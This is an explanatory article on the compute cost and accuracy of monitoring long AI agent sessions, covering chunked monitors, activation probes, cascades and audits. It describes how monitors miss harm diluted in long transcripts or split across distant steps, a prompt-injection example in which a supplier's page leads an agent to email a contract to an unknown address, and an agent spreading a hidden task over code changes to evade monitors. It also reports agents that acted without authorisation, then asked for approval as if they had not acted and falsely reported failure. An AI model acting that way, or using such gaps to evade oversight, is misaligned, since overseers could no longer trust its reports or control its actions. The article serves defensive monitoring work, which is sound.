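| Length in words | Whole text: F1 | 512-word chunks: F1 | False alarms | 64-word chunks: F1 | False alarms |
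|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 83% | 82% | 14% | 81% | 22% |
| 1,024 | 74% | 78% | 17% | 80% | 31% |
| 4,096 | 60% | 78% | 22% | 80% | 44% |
| 16,384 | 49% | 78% | 30% | 77% | 64% |
| 32,768 | 40% | 78% | 35% | 76% | 75% |

Chunking nearly doubles the F1 score at the greatest length, but this overstates its value for monitoring. About 58% of the test texts were harmful, so a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 score of 73%. Reading in 64-word chunks scores only slightly higher and flags three-quarters of safe texts. Such a monitor would be useless in deployment, where nearly all sessions are harmless. The researchers also removed any padding that a set of guard models flagged, so real transcripts might cause more false alarms. Whole-text and chunked reading need to be compared at the same false-alarm rate, and this table does not include that comparison.

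An operator with access to a guard model's weights can instead sharpen attention in the small group of heads that focus most on harmful text. This raised the average F1 score across all lengths from 65% to 76%, and false alarms from 17% to 22%. Chunking, with the chunk size chosen for each length, reached an F1 score of 82% but raised false alarms to 29%.

Suppose the monitor reads the example session in chunks of 20,000 tokens, each repeating the last 5,000 tokens of the one before. A new chunk starts every 15,000 tokens, so 13 chunks cover the transcript. The monitor reads 260,000 tokens, which costs $1.30 on Opus 5, compared with $1.00 for reading the whole transcript once. Instructions of 2,000 tokens per chunk would add at most another 13 cents. The cost grows in proportion to the length of the session.

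The threshold must be stricter than for a single reading. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of clean chunks and its errors were independent, it would flag 12% of clean sessions. To flag only 2% of clean sessions, it would have to flag only about 0.16% of clean chunks, and the stricter threshold would make it miss some problems it would otherwise catch. The operator can set the threshold directly by taking the highest chunk score from each clean session and choosing a value that only 2% of those scores exceed.

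Chunking also separates events that belong together. With an overlap of 5,000 tokens, any passage of up to 5,000 tokens appears whole in at least one chunk, but the supplier's page and the email are 60,000 tokens apart, so no chunk contains both. Chunks of 80,000 tokens with an overlap of 61,000 would keep them together, and the monitor would read about 627,000 tokens at a cost of $3.13. However, the operator cannot know in advance how large an overlap the next attack will require.

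Cutting at fixed lengths can also separate an action from its result. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) instead splits at natural breaks between steps and carries a memory from one chunk to the next. Like any summary, the memory may leave out an event that looked harmless at the time.

Showing a monitor more of the transcript does not necessarily solve this problem. Xu cites an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland in which an agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors that only received more history remained easy to evade, but adding one that tracked suspicious links between changes reduced evasion from 93% to 47%. The judge in *ScopeBench* can instead search the full transcript and retrieve individual steps with their surrounding context, so it can trace an address in an email back to the page it came from, but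 it may miss anything it has no reason to search for.

### When accuracy fails before the budget does

Dilution depends on how much text the monitor reads in one check, not on the session total that determines cost. An operator could easily afford the $4.00 it costs to have Opus 5 read an 800,000-token transcript once, but the monitor could still miss the attack. Sampling five verdicts on the same transcript would cost more but leave the harmful passage just as diluted.

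With a small guard model, detection can fail early in a session. Average detection fell to 25% at 33,000 words, or about 44,000 tokens, which the example session reaches at call 44. By then, even a cumulative monitor on Opus 5 would have cost only about 75 cents in input tokens.

The padding test gives the operator the longest view at which the monitor still catches enough known cases. Keeping each view below that length also stops the monitor's cost from growing quadratically. Suppose the limit is 100,000 tokens and the monitor checks at every call, dropping the older half of its view each time the view fills up and then letting it grow again. Over 1,000 calls, this would cost about $47 on Opus 5, compared with $256 for rereading the full transcript. The operator would still need a log or source labels to connect events too far apart to fit in one view.

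## Combining cheap and expensive checks within a budget

An operator can run a check that needs very little compute on every step of a session and save a more compute-intensive one for steps that look suspicious. The checks that need the least compute reuse what the agent's model has already computed.

### Reusing the agent's own computation

While a model processes a token, each layer produces a vector for it, called an activation. Because of attention, the activation at the latest token can reflect anything earlier in the context. A probe is a small classifier that reads these vectors. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

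score = w · h + b

where h is the activation, and the weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled examples. The probe never rereads the transcript, because the agent's model has already done the quadratic part of the work.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token. Scoring all 200,000 tokens of the example session with the probe would take about as much arithmetic as running that classifier on ten tokens.

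Customers of a closed model can't use a probe because they never receive the model's activations. They can still reuse the agent's KV cache by sending the agent's context back to the same model with a question at the end, such as whether the user asked for the pending action. The server reads the context from the cache, processes the question and generates a verdict. The agent program leaves the question and verdict out of the agent's next call so they don't affect its work.

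This saves a customer very little. Asking a 100-token question at every call of the example session would cost about $10.15 on Claude Opus 5, of which $10.05 is for cache reads. The total excludes the pending actions and the verdicts. A separate cumulative monitor with its own cache costs $11.20. The provider saves more, because it does not process the transcript a second time or keep a second cache.

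Both methods make the monitor less independent of the agent. If the supplier's hidden comment has led the model to send the contract, it may also lead the same model to classify that action as acceptable. A probe cannot follow instructions, but it reads activations that the comment has already influenced.

### Probe against reasoning monitor

*The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) compares a probe with a separate monitor. The tasks came in pairs that differed in one fact, such as a line of policy or a message from a file's owner, which made the same action authorised in one task and unauthorised in the other. Four open-weight models carried out the tasks with simulated tools. The probe read each model's activations after the model had reasoned about its next step and before it wrote the tool request. The probe's training data included the authorised version of each action, so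 it could not succeed just by recognising risky kinds of action.

The separate monitor, Qwen3.8-27B, read the history and the agent's reasoning, then reasoned before answering. The table shows the computation it used per action over 3,424 decisions, as a multiple of the computation the agent used for its own turn.

| Agent | Parameters used per token | Monitor without cache | Monitor with cache |
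|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, dense | 25.6 billion | 7 times | 4 times |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B, dense | 26.5 billion | 16 times | 8 times |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, mixture of experts | 3.8 billion | 83 times | 41 times |
| gpt-oss-20b, mixture of experts | 3.6 billion | 108 times | 64 times |

The probe added about one part in 100 million to the agent's computation.

The monitor's compute as a multiple of the agent's depends heavily on the set-up. The monitor used 25.6 billion parameters per token whichever agent it was checking, so the multiple is highest for the small mixture-of-experts agents. It also wrote about 1,800 tokens of reasoning per verdict. At two operations per parameter per token, that reasoning accounts for roughly 70 to 85% of the monitor's compute with caching. Caching cannot reduce the compute spent on writing this reasoning, but a monitor that wrote only a score would avoid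 it.

The monitor took 33 seconds per verdict on one H100 GPU, longer than the agents' turns. Scoring an action with the probe took 32 to 97 milliseconds, nearly all of it for an extra pass through the model to collect the activations. If the agent had to wait for every check, the monitor would add 110 minutes to the example session of about 28 minutes, while the probe would add at most 20 seconds.

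The probe and the monitor were similarly accurate, with AUCs of 0.941 and 0.944. On the actions that both scored, the monitor had a small lead that is unlikely to be due to chance. The lead was larger for distinguishing unauthorised actions from their authorised versions, where the permission appears in the text. At its chosen threshold, the probe flagged 84 to 98% of violations, depending on the agent, and 7 to 14% of the authorised versions.

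Fayyazi and colleagues also used the probe to prevent violations. When it flagged an action, their software had the agent rewrite the turn while a vector added to its activations steered it away from the violation. Doing this once often only delayed the violation. On Gemma, 70% of the violations prevented this way happened anyway within the next six turns, so even an accurate check that takes little compute needs to run throughout the session. Checking every action worked better, reducing the share of unauthorised tasks that ended in a violation from 68% to 15% on Gemma, but only from 77% to 63% on gpt-oss.

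### When the probe shares the agent's mistake

The probe in these experiments appears to detect whether the agent believes an action is unauthorised, so it can miss unauthorised actions when the agent has been deceived. On the prompt injection benchmark AgentDojo, the original probe flagged only 7 to 9% of the actions that planted instructions had caused, at a threshold that flagged 10% of harmless actions, which is no better than flagging actions at random. The agents had mistaken the planted text for the user's own request, and gpt-oss mentioned a reason for doubt before only 2% of these actions.

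Retraining the probe on 29 AgentDojo tasks raised its detection rate to 88 or 89%. On tasks left out of training, the retrained probe and the same steering reduced successful attacks from 11.7% to 5.7% on Gemma and from 28.5% to 17.5% on gpt-oss. An operator therefore needs training examples of each kind of failure the probe should catch. Fayyazi and colleagues did not test agents trained to hide their intentions from the probe.

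The original probe also made no difference when agents failed to check an airline's rules and so broke them. Violations occurred in 15.0% of sessions with the probe and 14.2% without it. In the supplier example, the agent might believe that the user wants the contract sent. A separate monitor given only the user's request and the email could still flag the unknown address.

### Adding up small changes over a session

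A probe can also look for harm that develops over several steps. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, describe a system called DART that takes the activation at the last token after each user message or tool result. It measures how far the activation has moved in a direction associated with harmful sessions and adds up these movements. After step t, the total is

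A(t) = (h(t+1) − h(0)) · u

where h(0) is the activation after the system prompt, h(t+1) is the current one and u is the direction. All the steps in between cancel out, so each check takes the same small amount of work however long the session is.

Ordinary steps also move the activation, and the movement depends mainly on how far into the session the step occurs and whether its text came from a tool. Over a session, these movements can hide an attack, so Wang and colleagues adjusted the direction to exclude most of them. On ASEval, a benchmark that plants instructions in otherwise harmless sessions, this raised the share of attacks caught from 7–40%, depending on the model, to 60–85%.

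DART raised no false alarms on ASEval, but it was tested on only 40 harmless sessions per model, so the true false-alarm rate for any one model could be as high as 9%. On MT-AgentRisk, where a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking turns, DART caught every attack on all six models and flagged an average of 12% of harmless sessions.

DART added between 0.14 and 0.56 seconds per step. A rival approach, in which another model simulates what the agent might do next, added about 6.7 seconds on the same machine. Over 200 steps, DART would add less than two minutes and the simulation about 22 minutes.

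An investigator can also use the largest single movement to decide where to look. In ASEval, that movement fell on a planted instruction 78 to 83% of the time for five of the six models, compared with 22 to 30% by chance.

The response to a flag matters as much as detection. DART then adds a reminder to the agent's context, quoting the suspicious text and telling the agent not to act on it. Attack success fell from 84% to 25% on MT-AgentRisk and from 97% to 52% on ASEval, where any harmful session that did not end in a refusal counts as a success. On a third benchmark, however, the reminder raised the success rate of data-stealing attacks on Qwen3-8B from 33% to 87%. Wang and colleagues explain that small models may read the quoted instruction as a new command. An operator using a small model would do better to block the action.

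DART has not been shown to work in long sessions; the ASEval sessions averaged 6.7 steps. On Qwen3-8B, harmless steps still raised the total slightly after the adjustment, so a threshold chosen on short sessions could flag many harmless sessions of 200 calls.

### Probes and very long inputs

Like language-model monitors, probes can miss a short harmful passage in a long input. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They tested the probes on long inputs by surrounding requests with entire code repositories, and the harmless versions averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table compares several probes with a prompted language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

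| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens only | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring short window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
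| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

Averaging scores over the whole prompt dilutes a harmful request until it has almost no effect on the result. An attention probe gives more weight to tokens that look relevant, but in a very long prompt the other tokens still outweigh them. Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids dilution, but the more tokens a harmless prompt has, the more likely one is to score highly by accident. The researchers' preferred probe averages scores within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, which ignores most isolated peaks.

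Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much. The window design did nearly as well after training only on short prompts, but it still missed about a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns, roughly twice as many as Flash missed. These tests covered prompts to a chatbot, so an operator would need to repeat them on agent transcripts. The results helped Google deploy probes in Gemini.

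### What a cascade costs

A cascade runs a cheap check on every case and passes some cases on to a more expensive check. Its average cost per case is

cost = c₁ + s × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the cheap check, c₂ is the cost of the expensive one, and s is the share of cases passed on.

Anthropic uses cascades to screen conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In one version, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and sent it about 10% of conversations. By the formula, the cascade costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the second classifier on everything. The first classifier accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share Cunningham and colleagues report.

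The production version replaced the first classifier with a probe on the model's activations and escalated 5.5% of traffic. Because the probe uses almost no compute, the formula gives 0.055, about an eighth of the earlier compute, which matches the reported figure. Replacing the first classifier saved far more compute than escalating fewer conversations could have.

In a trial on a month of real traffic, the full system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal, fewer than one in a hundred of those the probe had sent to the second stage. Human testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to defeat the system and found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. They had found two in 226,000 attempts against an older system that ran a single classifier on everything. These are too few weaknesses to show that the cascade is safer, and its second stage used a newer model, but there is no sign that using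 less compute made the system weaker.

Combining scores may explain why the system still performed well. When it passes a conversation to the classifier, it averages the classifier's score with the probe's. In tests, the errors of the probe and classifier were more independent than those of two text classifiers, so averaging could correct some of the mistakes either would make alone.

In Kramár and colleagues' cascade, a probe clears prompts that score below one threshold, flags those above a second, and passes only the uncertain ones in between to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the cascade had a lower error score than Flash alone, although the margins of error overlap, and it cost about a fiftieth as much.

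### A cascade on the example session

Suppose a small model that costs $1 per million tokens reads each message of the example session once, for 20 cents. In 5% of sessions it finds something suspicious, and a large model at $5 per million tokens then reads the whole transcript once, for $1.00. The average cost per session is

$0.20 + 0.05 × $1.00 = $0.25

A cached cumulative monitor on the large model costs $11.20, about 45 times as much as the cascade. Most of the saving comes from not rereading transcripts. If the large model read every finished transcript once, with no first stage, it would cost $1.00 per session. The cascade is cheaper than that as long as the small model sends fewer than 80% of sessions to the large one.

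Keeping the share at 5% is hard because false alarms add up over 200 messages. If the small model's errors were independent, it could flag at most about one harmless message in 3,900. A much less accurate model would escalate nearly every long session.

The operator could instead send 5% of individual calls to the large model, which would read the transcript up to each one. If the ten flagged calls were evenly spaced, those readings would cost about $1.70 with caching, bringing the total to $1.90. This costs more than a single reading at the end, but the large model can assess each flagged action before it takes effect.

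The large model cannot catch anything the small model doesn't pass on. In the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, a monitor that read only the newest message caught 78% of harmful projects split into innocent-looking requests, while a cumulative monitor caught 96%. If the first monitor decided what the second one saw, together they would catch between 74% and 78%, depending on how much their misses overlap, and better reasoning in the second stage would not raise the total above 78%.

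The operator should therefore set the first threshold low and accept more false alarms at that stage. Passing half of all sessions to the large model would cost only 70 cents per session. Several cheap checks can also feed the second stage. A new email recipient, a source label that has become untrusted and a high probe score could each be enough to send a session to the large model, so a harmful session gets a second reading if any one check catches it.

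### Sampling what the first stage passes

An operator can look for missed cases by sending a random sample of unflagged sessions to the large model. A 1% sample adds about one cent per session. But finding rare harm requires a large sample. If one unflagged session in 1,000 is harmful, the operator must check about 3,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one harmful session. That would cost about $3,000, and the large model might still miss the harm.

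Measuring the small model's miss rate takes less compute with known harmful cases than with random sampling, because every known case contributes to the measurement. Random sampling can still find kinds of harm that nobody thought to include in the test. It also gives every session that passes the small model some chance of being checked by the large one.

### Blocking an action or auditing it later

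A blocking check runs before an action takes effect, while an audit examines the session afterwards. In the supplier example, only a blocking check could have stopped the contract from being sent. An audit could still find the email and identify other sessions in which an agent visited the same page, and the people affected could then be warned.

An audit doesn't delay the agent, so the operator can use a slow reasoning model. The auditor also sees how the session ended, which can make an ambiguous action easier to judge. But it may have to find one harmful step in the middle of a long transcript, where monitors do worst. Blocking makes most sense for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending messages, making payments or deleting data. An audit is often enough for changes that are easy to reverse, such as edits to files with a saved history.

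A cascade also makes blocking faster. If a probe checks all 200 calls of the example session and the 33-second reasoning monitor checks only the ten most suspicious, the agent's total wait drops from 110 minutes to about six, most of it on those ten calls.

Fayyazi and colleagues found a good reason to have the software, rather than the agent, request permission. Some agents took an unauthorised action and then requested approval as if they had not yet done it. When the request was refused, they reported that they had been unable to complete the action. Among 1,081 violations where the agent had already seen that the action was unauthorised, its final report was false 70% of the time after such a request and 8% of the time otherwise. A person who sees only the request cannot tell that the action has already happened. Software can avoid this confusion by holding back the action before requesting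 permission.

### How much people can review

In one version of their system, Fayyazi and colleagues had the agent rewrite its turn after the first flag and sent later flags to an approver. On Gemma, this reduced violations from 70% to 9% of unauthorised tasks without preventing any authorised work. The approver was a program that knew each task's rules. A deployed system would need a person or a model instead.

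When a language model acted as the approver, its instructions made a large difference. Telling it to refuse unclear requests could have reduced the share of authorised tasks completed on the Muse model from 99.5% to 85%. When it could pass unclear requests to a person instead, the figure was 96%, with the same limit on violations. Across all four models, 25% of 608 requests went to a person. These are worst-case estimates from recorded requests, so they do not show how agents would behave while waiting for an answer.

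Reviewers' time can easily cost more than the model's tokens. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 sessions a day with 200 checks each, and the monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, as Anthropic's did in its test. If a person took two minutes to review each of the 800 false blocks, the work would take about 27 hours a day. At $60 an hour, that would be $1.60 per session, more than six times the cost of the 25-cent cascade. If a model settled three-quarters of the cases, people would still spend almost seven hours a day on the rest.

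A person who sees mostly false alarms may also start approving requests too readily. People miss most dangerous commands when they have to approve many routine ones, so sending them fewer requests can make review both cheaper and better. The operator can raise the threshold for involving a person without raising the first stage's threshold, because the large model between them can clear most false alarms.

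### What developers say they run

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking that reviewed sessions from OpenAI's internal coding agents after they ended. It read the agents' tool use and reasoning and sent suspicious cases to people. According to AiNews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks*, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions in about five months and sent about 1,000 to human reviewers. That is fewer than one session in 10,000 and about seven a day, few enough for people to examine each one carefully. Blocking actions in real time was still a future goal.

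By October, OpenAI had added layers before and after the model that reviews sessions. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and human response. This order resembles a cascade that starts with the cheapest check. OpenAI says the aim is to let people intervene before an incident escalates. It tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and it also audits current internal traffic, which can reveal problems that the prepared tests don't include.

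OpenAI uses other protections alongside monitoring. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers alignment, isolated environments for models during research, and safeguards that block actions or requests. An isolated environment limits the harm an agent can do before a slow reviewer reaches its session, which makes it safer to rely on later audits.

Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code blocks actions while the agent works. It also saves its more expensive check for riskier steps, but it uses simple rules to select them.

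OpenAI's March system read the agent's reasoning, which can reveal why it took an action, while Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations in case they sway the monitor. Whether to show the monitor this material partly depends on when the check runs. A blocking monitor mainly has to decide whether the user authorised the action, and the user's messages are the best evidence of that. An auditor also has to explain what went wrong. In the supplier example, the agent's reasoning might show an auditor that the agent took the address from the supplier's page.
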